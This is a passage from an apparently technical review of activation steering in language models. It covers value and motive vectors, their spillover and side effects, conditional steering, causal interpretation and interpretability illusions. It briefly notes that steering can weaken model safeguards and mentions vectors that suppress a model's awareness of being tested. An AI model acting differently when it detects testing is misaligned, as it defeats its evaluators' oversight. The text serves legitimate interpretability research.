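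If the unit directions for two values, d₁ and d₂, have a cosine of 0.8, the corrected push for changing only the first value is 2.78d₁ − 2.22d₂. This moves the state by 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1 along the first direction and by 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0 along the second. The corrected push has length 1.67, compared with 1 for the uncorrected push. It resembles Xu and Sun's attempt to steer with the difference between two ethical theories.

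To test the correction, Pan and colleagues used judge models to decide whether a steered or an unsteered answer put more emphasis on a given value, so a score of 50% means no effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, uncorrected steering scored 55.2% on the target value and an average of 49.4% on the others. With the correction, the scores were 56.8% and 42.9%. The net effect, the target's score minus the average for the others, rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points.

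Most of this gain comes from the other values, not the target. Before the correction, their score was within a point of 50%, so the overlap between directions had not visibly increased their emphasis. After it, the answers emphasised the other values less than unsteered answers did, and their fall of 7.1 points below 50% was slightly larger than the target's rise of 6.8 above it. This fall counts as an improvement on the measure, and it is one for a user who wants one topic to dominate, but it is a new off-target effect for a user who wants everything else to stay as it was. Removing overlap between vectors therefore doesn't guarantee that other values stay unchanged.

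### The motives of a whistleblower

Motives can be tested more directly, because a story can state one motive and the model can then rate all the others. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a scenario in which Dr Bauer, a physician, learns that a colleague bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. He either keeps silent or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. Answering as a member of the public, the model rates from 1 to 6 its agreement with statements about his motives, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others." Twelve statements cover four motives: duty, concern for others ("prosocial"), self-interest, and intent to harm ("competitive"). As in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives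 each one.

To build the directions, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differ only in the stated motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog. His motive is that the lease forbids it, that he worries about the dog, that he wants the tenant's larger flat, or that he wants to get the tenant into trouble. The competitive-minus-prosocial direction is the average hidden state just before the model gives its rating for texts about intent to harm, minus the same average for texts about concern for others. A dose of 1 adds the full difference, which has a length of 20.6 at layer 30.

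The initial experiment used ratings of the three statements about intent to harm, one about self-interest and one about concern for others. At doses between −1 and 1, the vector changed the ratings of intent to harm but barely changed the other two. At a dose of 2, the rating of self-interest also rose, to 2.60. At −2, the ratings of self-interest and concern for others both fell close to the bottom of the scale, to 1.34 and 1.26.

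The controls support the claim that the effect is specific when steering is weak. Wu and Shi built another direction from duty minus self-interest, removed the part it shared with the first, and gave it the same length. It moved the rating of concern for others but hardly changed intent to harm, so a push of this length doesn't move every rating. Five random directions of the same length were less useful as a control because they left the model unable to answer with a number. This shows that the motive direction disrupts the model unusually little, but not which ratings a weaker random push would change.

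A larger experiment, with all twelve statements, gave less favourable results. Wu and Shi built a vector for each motive against its opposite (intent to harm against duty, and self-interest against concern for others) and chose the dose that brought the model's average rating of that motive to the level of human participants. Without steering, the model rated the two good motives higher than people did and the two bad motives lower. The table shows how far each rating moved, calculated from the differences Wu and Shi report. "Length" in the table is the dose multiplied by the length of the vector.

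| Push | Dose | Length | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards intent to harm | 0.88 | 39 | not given | +0.25 | +0.83 | +0.70 |
| Towards self-interest | 0.92 | 41 | not given | +0.62 | +0.89 | +0.65 |
| Away from concern for others | 0.27 | 11 | −0.04 | −0.53 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Away from duty | 0.90 | 31 | −0.39 | −1.34 | lower | lower |

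Only the push away from concern for others is fairly specific. The push towards intent to harm raises self-interest more than it raises intent to harm, and the push away from duty lowers concern for others more than three times as much as it lowers duty. The lengths of the pushes may explain why steering became unspecific at doses below 1 here but not in the initial experiment. The three unspecific pushes have lengths of 31 to 41, and a dose of 2 in the initial experiment had a length of 41. This comparison is rough because the two experiments steered at different layers, and hidden states may be longer at one layer than at the other.

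### A push towards higher ratings

Wu and Shi attribute these shifts to valence, meaning that the vectors separate good motives from bad ones but not one bad motive from another. That fits the joint rise in self-interest and intent to harm, but the rating of concern for others should then have fallen when the model was steered towards a bad motive, and it rose. The rise is especially odd for the self-interest vector, which points away from the texts about concern for others.

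Every reported rating in the table moves in the same direction as its target, as it would under a general push towards higher or lower numbers. The vectors probably contain such a push, because Wu and Shi recorded the hidden states just before the model answered prompts about the steered motive. The model was about to give a high rating when the text stated that motive and a low one when it stated the opposite. The two sets of ratings were 2.3 to 2.7 points apart, so the difference between the hidden states includes the difference between a high and a low answer. Recording the states on prompts that ask about something else would remove this part of the difference.

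Higher numbers can't fully explain the results, because the short pushes in the initial experiment moved some ratings and not others. The model's rating of duty also didn't fall steadily as the dose of the duty vector increased. Up to a dose of 0.8, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.26 above the human rating, but at a dose of 1 it was 0.80 below.

### A probe that reads but can't steer

Wu and Shi also tried using the weights of a probe that recognises intent to harm as a steering direction. The average positions of the competitive and prosocial texts are only 0.07 units apart along this direction. Pushes of up to five times that distance barely changed the ratings, and pushes of ten to twenty times stopped the model from answering with a number.

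The probe works on hidden states in which every dimension has been rescaled to the same standard deviation. Converting its weights back to the original units means dividing each by that dimension's original standard deviation. If two dimensions have equal weights but standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the converted weights are in the ratio of 1 to 100, and the direction lies almost entirely in the dimension that varies less. Small differences in that dimension may be enough to detect a motive, but a push of 1 along it shifts the hidden state by ten standard deviations.

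This also weakens the comparison in the paper's title. Wu and Shi use probes to estimate how strongly the model represents each motive, on a scale where 0 is the level of texts stating the opposite motive and 1 is the level of texts stating the motive itself. When Dr Bauer reports to the compliance office or the authorities, the probe's readings for intent to harm (0.10 and 0.16) don't differ reliably from the ratings (−0.02 and 0.01). For concern for others, the readings are 0.05 and 0.08 but the ratings are 0.79 and 0.75. Wu and Shi conclude that the model reports more virtue than it represents. But the ratings might depend on information that the probe misses, and they acknowledge that a reading near zero rules out only a signal along the probe's direction.

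Other researchers disagree about how general the problem is. *BACH-V* (2026) describes a value probe's direction as suitable for both reading and steering, and steers at a range of tokens instead of one. Pan and colleagues call their probe directions causally inert, but in their comparison a probe direction has a net effect of 5.8 points, nearly the same as the 5.9 points for the uncorrected difference of means.

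### Coherence and control

A vector that merely favoured one kind of answer would not be expected to strengthen neighbouring values more than opposing ones. The better methods in Abootorabi and colleagues' study show this pattern in both behaviour and cosine similarities, which suggests that their vectors carry some information about how values relate in human writing. The model may use this information only to predict what people write, without holding the values itself.

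The circle describes people, so it is an indirect standard for a model. A closer one is how the same model's responses change when the text gives a reason for them to change. Wu and Shi tested this by adding a sentence that gives Dr Bauer a grudge against his colleague. The ratings of intent to harm rose by 0.20 on their scale and the probe's reading rose by 0.24, while the readings for duty and concern for others fell by 0.20 to 0.40. So the model does relate these motives sensibly when it reads about them. Steering towards intent to harm raised concern for others instead, which suggests that at this strength the vector did something other than reproduce the effect of reading about the grudge.

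Spillover can be a problem for someone who wants control, even when it fits a theory of values. In Schwartz's theory, following rules is opposed to choosing one's own actions, so steering with a vector that faithfully captured respect for rules should make a model value independence less. A developer who wanted a rule-abiding assistant with undiminished independence would have to counteract the opposition that the vector correctly represents. Pan and colleagues' weights allow this in principle, since a user can request both values at once. However, the weights set only the position of the hidden state, and the model's later layers determine how that position affects the answer.

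## Loss of fluency, knowledge and unrelated behaviour

Steering towards one value can also damage abilities and habits unrelated to values. Moderate steering usually leaves most of a model's knowledge and fluency intact, but it can considerably change the model's moral verdicts, political answers and behaviour towards users. A good score on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that steering changed only its target. The most detailed measurements come from steering for other purposes, such as making models more accurate or less biased.

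### Morality and politics change more than reasoning

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on the 18 datasets of *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as *SteeringControl* (2025). They used five steering methods to reduce one problem at a time, either hallucinations (claims that a model invents), social bias or refusals. One dataset contains short moral scenarios from ETHICS, and others cover political opinions, science questions, flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation.

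They summarise the unintended changes in a number called entanglement,

E = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²],

where y and y′ are the scores before and after steering on each of the n datasets outside the target. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. However, a large change on one dataset can still disappear in the average. If steering lowers the score on one of 16 datasets by 0.26 and leaves the other 15 unchanged, the entanglement is only 0.26/4 = 0.065.

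Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. For moral and political judgment and for behaviour towards users, it exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. Some of that 5% may be noise, because entanglement can't be negative, so random changes always increase it. The datasets on behaviour towards users have only about 110 prompts each. If steering changed the result on 22 of them at random, the score would typically move by √22/110, or about 4%. Random changes to the same share of the moral dataset's 750 questions would typically move its score by only 1.6%.

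Steering models to refuse less lowered their accuracy on commonsense morality by up to 26%, the largest loss on the moral scenarios. The loss was severe in Llama but negligible in Qwen, so this kind of steering does not always cause it.

Even the large loss may reflect invalid answers rather than worse moral judgment. Siu and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it doesn't contain one of the permitted options, because a user would have to deal with such answers too. The score therefore doesn't separate failures to answer in the required form from failures of moral judgment. In their standard set-up, Llama gave 644 invalid answers to the moral scenarios, out of 18,750 answers across 25 combinations of method and goal. This is only 3.4% overall, but a fall of 26% on one combination amounts to only 195 questions, so the invalid answers could account for much of the fall if they came mostly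 from a few combinations. Qwen, which showed negligible damage, gave no invalid answers.

Steering against hallucination changed the models' political opinions in no consistent direction. The shifts ranged from 25% rightward to 28% leftward, and Gemma and Llama moved in opposite directions although both hallucinated less. For this dataset, Siu and colleagues scored the answers by probability, so invalid answers can't explain the shifts. A developer who has tested the side effects on one model can't assume that another will respond the same way.

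With about 450 comparisons of this kind per model, about 22 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Siu and colleagues correct their significance tests for this. They compare methods by the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which is harder to interpret. They measure effectiveness as the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that steering closes, but they don't adjust entanglement in the same way. For example, raising the target score from 0.95 to 0.96 closes 20% of the gap. If entanglement is 0.02, the ratio is 10, even though the unintended changes are twice as large as the intended one. In Gemma and Qwen, one method of steering against bias had ratios of 7.05 and 8.37, but no method closed as much as 20% of the gap on bias.

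### Why one push changes many things

One likely cause is that a model represents more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions. The directions for these concepts then can't all be at right angles, so pushing the state along one also moves it along others. Siu and colleagues suggest this explanation, known as superposition, but didn't test it.

For example, suppose a hidden state with two numbers has to represent three things: care, formality, and whether the answer is complete. The directions could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which spreads them as evenly as possible. Each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5, so a push of 4 towards care moves the state by −2 along each of the other two directions. Suppose also that the model ends an answer only when the state's position along the completeness direction is above zero, and that this position normally reaches 1. The push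 of 4 lowers it to −1, so the answer never ends. A push of 1 would lower it only to 0.5, and the answer would end as usual. An overlap between directions can therefore have no visible effect when the push is small but ruin every answer when it is larger.

A real model, however, has enough dimensions for its directions to overlap much less than this. Among 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine can be as small as about 0.015. A push of 4 along one direction would then move the state by only 0.06 along each of the others. A large change in another behaviour therefore suggests that its direction overlaps with the target direction more than lack of space requires. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes such effects to subspaces (sets of a few dimensions) that several kinds of behaviour share.

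A push can also do damage without any overlap by taking the hidden state outside its usual range. Models such as Llama and Qwen rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the standard length is 5, the state (3, 4, 0) already has that length. Adding 12 to the third number increases the length to 13, and rescaling to 5 gives (1.15, 1.54, 4.62). The next layer receives the first two numbers at 38% of their original size, even though the push didn't change them directly.

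In general, a push at right angles to the hidden state, with a length of ρ times the state's own, leaves the original content at

1/√(1 + ρ²)

of its size. This is 98% at a ρ of 0.20, the limit in Yu and colleagues' main experiment, 71% at 1 and 45% at 2. Because the formula applies to any direction, it also helps explain why large random pushes damage text.

### The cost of a larger dose

Researchers often measure the overall disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

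KL = Σ p · log(p/q),

where p is the unsteered probability of each possible next token and q its steered probability. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.12. Siu and colleagues discard any combination of layer and dose with an average divergence above 0.1 on ordinary requests. When they dropped this limit, steering was more effective against hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

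*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports the divergence at five doses in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The vector makes the model rely more on the text in a prompt, so it isn't a moral direction. The third column of the table is calculated from the first row, assuming that the divergence grows with the square of the dose.

| Dose | KL, context vector | KL expected from the square of the dose | KL, random vector |
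|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | – | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.181 |

The fit is almost exact, for a mathematical reason. The divergence is zero without steering and cannot be negative, so its minimum is at a dose of zero. Near the minimum of a smooth curve, the value grows with the square of the distance from it. The intended effect on a logit difference grows roughly in proportion to a small dose. Halving a small dose therefore roughly halves the intended effect but cuts the divergence to about a quarter, which is the best general argument for small doses.

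The random vectors produce 54 to 60% of the context vector's divergence, so more than half of this disturbance would occur after adding any vector of the same length. The divergence includes intended changes as well as damage, because a steering vector that changes a verdict must also change the probabilities of the words that express it. Measuring the divergence on unrelated requests, as Siu and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

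At a dose of 20, the context vector helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none, much better than most vectors did in the experiments on reversals. Accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on MMLU and from 75.4% to 75.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Neither fall is statistically significant, but with 1,000 questions per test, the MMLU result is also compatible with a true loss of about six points. When the model answered from memory, without a supplied text, its accuracy stayed close to the unsteered 31.6% up to a dose of 25, then dropped to 29.8% at 30 and 28.2% at 40.

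Moral vectors show a similar but less regular pattern. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports the accuracy of steered models at eleven doses on MMLU, HellaSwag (which tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of a text) and ETHICS. Stronger steering caused slight losses that varied considerably between tests and vectors. The consequentialist and emotional vectors had a clearer trade-off at high doses.

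On the commonsense part of ETHICS, accuracy was highest at large positive doses for all three moral vectors. The paper interprets this as an improvement in moral judgment. As with Shi's framing vector, a general push towards one answer could also explain it, since three vectors with different contents had the same effect. Separate results for acceptable and unacceptable acts would help distinguish these explanations. On the deontology and justice parts, accuracy was the same at every dose. The vectors may be harmless there, or the model's answers may have been too one-sided for the vectors to change.

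Editing many layers can leave a model's fluency and other abilities mostly intact. Yuan and colleagues, who adjust the hidden state by a different amount for each input, report that their models kept most of their ability in arithmetic, trivia and translation between English and French. Their ratings of the steered texts for fluency and coherence were also consistently high.

### Failures that appear only with misleading text

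Checks of fluency and performance on unrelated tests can miss a serious failure in behaviour closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model remains fluent and does as well as before on unrelated tests. Control specificity means a closely related behaviour stays intact. Robust specificity means this behaviour also stays intact when the inputs change, including when someone designs them to mislead the model.

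One of their experiments steers models to answer from the text in a prompt instead of from what they learned in training. A typical question is who won the 1994 American college basketball championship. The model learned in training that Arkansas won, but the supplied text says Duke, and the steered model should answer Duke. To test control specificity, the experiment gives the model the question without any text, and the model should still answer Arkansas. To test robust specificity, it adds a text about Kentucky winning in 1996, which the model should ignore.

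Goyal and Daumé built each vector from 256 examples and tested it on 500 questions. The table gives accuracy before and after steering with the difference of means.

| Model | Text contradicts memory | MMLU | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 55% → 62% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 62% → 60% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 49% → 44% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
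| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 29% → 24% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

Three of the four models answer almost no questions correctly when the prompt contains an irrelevant text (last column), even though steering appears to work and do little harm in the first three columns. Four other steering methods showed the same pattern, with losses of 10 to 25 percentage points.

The test without a text may miss this failure because the vector probably makes the model copy from whatever text it has, relevant or not. Without a text, the model has nothing to copy, so the vector would have little effect. The check of answers from memory in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* has the same weakness, so it can't show whether that vector makes the model more likely to rely on text it should ignore.

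Goyal and Daumé also tried to prevent the failure when building the vectors, by adding examples of the behaviour they wanted to preserve, such as the basketball question without a text, answered "Arkansas". All the results above include this precaution. It probably didn't help, again because a vector that copies indiscriminately is consistent with these examples. Adding irrelevant texts to the training examples might work better, but the vector could still fail with texts that mislead in some new way.

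Whether steering is worthwhile depends on the texts a model is given. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raises accuracy by 17 points when the text contradicts the model's memory and lowers it by 21 points when the text is irrelevant. If the model were given only these two kinds of text, steering would raise its overall accuracy when more than 55% of them contradicted its memory. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share would have to exceed 64%.

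Goyal and Daumé also find that steering can weaken a model's safeguards even when ordinary safety tests show little change.

Similar failures could affect moral vectors. A model steered with a care vector might pass a questionnaire and keep the same MMLU score, yet treat any mention of suffering as decisive. Researchers could test for this by adding an irrelevant mention of suffering to a question about, say, a breach of contract, and checking whether the verdict changes.

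### What the general tests measure

Tests of general ability don't all detect the same damage. Goyal and Daumé measure fluency by perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. One method that combines a probe with an optimised vector raised Qwen's perplexity from 3.8 to 14.8, even though Qwen's MMLU score rose by one point. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can do well on it and still write badly.

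Perplexity can also miss a loss of fluency, because text that repeats one phrase is easy to predict and may score very well. Siu and colleagues limited the models' answers to 64 tokens, which is too few to show whether a longer answer would become incoherent or fail to end, as OLMo's answers did under the strongest steering in Xu and Sun's experiments.

A steering vector can improve the target behaviour while damaging the model's other abilities, and a test of the target alone would not show the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector optimised to produce the desired answers tied with one other method for the largest gain on the target, at 22 points. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 55% to 28%, close to guessing, and accuracy on arithmetic problems from 45% to 28%.

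All these tests require someone to decide in advance which side effects to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for others. The method compares texts that a model writes with and without an intervention, using matched prompts so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for effects of the intervention. It then tests the apparent differences statistically and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the effects it reports. This limit matters even more in an open-ended search than in a fixed set of tests. The method can only find effects that its prompts bring out, so a search with everyday questions might miss a change that appears only in responses to moral dilemmas.

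### Suppressing the wrong outputs

Steering may also suppress outputs unrelated to its target. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, compares the effects of steering pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

An overall measure of change can miss this difference. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a stereotypical answer, 0.3 to a fair one and 0.2 to an unrelated one. One vector might move 0.1 from the stereotypical answer to the fair one, as intended, while another moves 0.1 from the unrelated answer to the fair one. Both raise the probability of the fair answer to 0.4, but the second leaves the stereotypical answer at 0.5.

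The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes the hidden states more anisotropic, meaning that they vary mostly along a few directions. This would increase the overlap between unrelated concepts. Two unrelated differences between hidden states would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value if they could point anywhere in 4,096 dimensions. If almost all the variation were spread evenly over ten dimensions, the cosine would be about 0.32, and steering along one difference would move the state about a third as far along the other.

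This is a hypothesis, and fine-tuning doesn't always make moral directions worse. It made Llama's foundation directions easier to read in Yu and colleagues' tests, though not necessarily more precise for steering. Siu and colleagues and Goyal and Daumé tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show how much of the damage comes from the tuning. Repeating either experiment on the base versions would help to measure this.

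### Staying within the usual range

One remedy is to stop pushing once the hidden state reaches a normal position. Ordinary removal of a direction sets the state's position along it to zero, which may itself be unusual. In the small example from the opening section, harmless acts have positions between 2.2 and 3.6 along the harm direction, so zero is normal for neither kind of act. A variant that Siu and colleagues tested, called ACE, sets the position to the average of the comparison set:

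h′ = h − (h · v)v + (m₀ · v)v.

In the example, the average position of the harmless acts is 2.8. The harmful act (4, 6) has a position of 7.2, and the formula moves it to (1.36, 2.48), which has a position of 2.8. Ordinary removal would have moved it much further.

In Siu and colleagues' results, this precaution has no consistent advantage. For steering against hallucination, ACE has a better ratio of effectiveness to entanglement than ordinary removal in Llama and Qwen, but a worse one in Gemma. For bias, its ratio is worse in all three models (in Gemma, 2.00 against 5.22 for ordinary removal). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the precaution, because ordinary removal edits every layer and ACE edits only one.

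### Steering only the inputs that need it

A model can also leave most inputs alone. In conditional steering, a detector compares the prompt's hidden state with a condition vector c, which represents the kind of input that needs steering:

h′ = h + αv if cos(h, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise.

The threshold θ determines how readily the detector triggers steering. If the detector never responds to ordinary requests, steering can't affect them at any strength. If it responds to a fifth of them, the average change across all ordinary requests should be about a fifth of what unconditional steering would cause.

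Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering without their limit on the KL divergence. It was typically more effective against hallucination than unconditional steering with or without that limit, and it added only a little entanglement. It did worse against bias because the prompts about bias resembled the ordinary requests used to set the detector, so the detector responded when it shouldn't have.

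Even a perfect detector would not prevent side effects on inputs that need steering, because the model still receives the full steering vector there, including its overlap with directions for other behaviours. Conditionally steering Llama against hallucinations that contradict the given text still made it much more biased and less accurate on the moral scenarios.

Conditional steering of moral answers would need a way to detect when a moral concern is at stake. The foundation vectors would be poor detectors in the base models, given the 61% figure for authority posts. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the authority posts also flags about 35% of the social-norm texts. A trained classifier, like the one Liga and colleagues tested on their twins, could do much better.

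## Whether an unreliable direction can still be a cause

A direction can cause moral answers even if steering along it often moves them the wrong way. Steering data alone isn't enough to determine whether it does so through the concept it is named after.

### What makes something a cause

These experiments suit the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003), in which one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must affect the second variable only through the first. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle predicts storms but doesn't cause them. Likewise, if a probe can read a direction but changing that direction has no effect on the output, the direction doesn't cause the output.

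On this account, a cause has to change its effect in only some circumstances. The change can be small, can be an increase in some cases and a decrease in others, and can depend on other factors. A drug that lowers blood pressure in most patients and raises it in a few affects blood pressure in both groups. If a variable adds one to a model's verdict on half of all inputs and subtracts one on the other half, its average effect is zero, but it still affects every verdict.

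Steering along a real moral variable should raise the model's score for "acceptable" on some questions and lower it on others. For example, a model that gives more weight to suffering should approve more of comforting a child and less of mocking one. The reversals that Tan and colleagues counted are harder to explain this way, because they scored each question relative to the wanted answer, so a reversal meant that steering had moved the model away from that answer.

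A direction that is only one of several inputs to a model's output is still a cause of that output, and its reliability helps determine what kind. A contributing cause changes the output in some contexts. A controlling cause changes it as intended in nearly every ordinary context and has few other effects. A mislabelled cause changes the output through something other than the concept it is named for.

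### Two models that steer alike

Two hypothetical models show why researchers can't use steering to distinguish a contributing cause from a mislabelled one. Each model represents a scene with two numbers, m for the harm at stake and t for how grim the wording is. A researcher subtracts the numbers for mild accounts of harmless acts from those for grim accounts of harmful ones and gets the vector (1, 1). Adding this vector raises both m and t. The question's context acts as a gate g, which is +1 on 60% of inputs and −0.5 on the other 40%.

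In model 1, the score for the intended answer is g · m, and tone does nothing. In model 2, the score is g · t, and harm does nothing. One unit of the vector changes the score by g in either model, so the average effect is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4,

and 40% of inputs reverse. Steering has the same effect in both models on every input and at every dose, so more questions or more doses would not help. The table gives the change in score from several interventions, with the 60% group before the slash and the 40% group after it.

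| Intervention | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector (1, 1) | +1 / −0.5 | +1 / −0.5 |
| Remove the vector's direction from the state (2, 0) | −1 / +0.5 | −1 / +0.5 |
| Remove harm alone from the state (2, 0) | −2 / +1 | 0 / 0 |
| Add a rival vector for tone, (0, 1) | 0 / 0 | +1 / −0.5 |
| Rewrite the scene with one more unit of harm, same tone | +1 / −0.5 | 0 / 0 |

Removing the direction of the steering vector does not distinguish the models, because it removes harm and tone together. For example, it lowers both numbers in (2, 0) by one, giving (1, −1). A more informative test would remove a direction for harm that contains no tone, which might be found by comparing harmful and harmless acts described in equally flat language. The rival vector, for tone, would come from comparing grim and mild accounts of the same act.

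Rewriting the scene tests natural variation in m, without steering. In model 1, the same questions reverse after rewriting as under steering. A match like this would be strong evidence that the vector works through m, since a vector that worked some other way would not be expected to fail on those same questions. The test is difficult with ordinary text because people usually describe harmful acts in grim words. If harm and grim tone always rose together, it would be impossible to separate them using unsteered data.

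Few studies have tried more than one of these tests on the same vector. Shi tried two on the framing direction. Removing the direction changed little, and the model's position along it on neutral prompts did not predict how the model reasoned.

### Fat-handed interventions

Using the vector (1, 1) to measure the effect of harm is a fat-handed intervention. Xu and Sun, who take the term from a 2016 paper by Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter, define it as one that changes the named variable together with another variable that affects the outcome. If the other variable had no effect on the outcome, the vector would still change both, but the causal claim about harm would hold.

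Baumgartner and Gebharter write about mechanisms, where nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts. The same is true of concepts in a network. If the concept m is a pattern over thousands of numbers, changing m means changing those numbers. Changing them doesn't confound the experiment, because m consists of them, but tone is a confounder because it isn't part of harm.

Other cases are harder to classify. A vector for cruelty may make a model disapprove of everything, as the shared vector of Liga and colleagues does when reversed. If disapproval is a separate variable, the intervention is fat-handed, because it changes more than its target. If disapproval is part of representing something as cruel, the vector may be making the model represent scenes as cruel when they aren't. No experiment can settle which description is right until someone specifies what the concept of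 cruelty includes.

Xu and Sun borrow a standard from psychology. Naming a vector after the contrast used to produce it gives it an operational definition, but psychologists also want discriminant evidence, which shows that a procedure affects the named quantity more than related ones. The same standard applies when researchers use steering to measure something. Some researchers add a vector that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, to see how the model would behave in real use. If that vector also made the model more compliant, its behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to real use.

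### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

A push can also work through a route that is inactive in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it in a tiny network. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output always equals x. The first number is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input through to the output.

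Their method, activation patching along a single direction, replaces one hidden state's position along that direction with another's. For the inputs 1 and 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number from the second state into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The disconnected first number differs between the inputs, and the patch carries that difference into the dormant second number, which changes the output. Judging by the output, the network appears to store x along this direction.

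Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives away some milk, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. The researchers patched in activity from a sentence with the names in the other order to make the model answer "John". The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

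| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the neurons | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its mostly unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction among the neurons had a large effect, while patching all of them made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The second result would be strange if the neurons normally passed on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. By contrast, the direction in the hidden state passes the same checks.

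Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as reflecting how networks spread information over many numbers. Their main argument uses the tiny network, where everyone agrees that the third number is the right place to intervene. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test that exposes the illusory direction would also reject the right one.

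This argument depends on the length of the vector. The second part has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length one, it moves the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the loss larger. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0) then passes the test too. With a single output, the effective parts of all directions lie on the same line, so the network is too small to show whether the test works.

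Wu and colleagues also object that the direction among the neurons changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. They note that lowering an answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about half. The actual change was larger, since GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and a reduction of 46.7% brings them down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share such a task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. The criticism is more serious for a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts. Each direction may therefore do nothing more general than produce one particular answer.

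The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and also found a weak effect among the neurons (4%) and a strong one in the hidden state (70%).

Moral steering is less exposed to this problem in that researchers usually add the vectors to the hidden state, which carries everything the model has computed for that token, so no earlier component can send the signal around the intervention. A difference of means also has a zero for any number that never varies across inputs, so in the tiny network it is always a multiple of (1, 0, 1). A vector optimised for its effect on the output can have a nonzero value there. Steering is more exposed in that it can use any dose, whereas patching inserts only values that a real input produced. Patching the dormant number alone does nothing, because it is zero for every input, but adding 2 to it raises the output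 by 4.

On Woodward's account, the dormant number is still a cause of the output, because changing it would change the output, but it doesn't explain why ordinary outputs differ. Similarly, a sprinkler can make an office floor wet, but if it has never gone off, the cleaners better explain why the floor is wet every morning.

### When removal changes nothing

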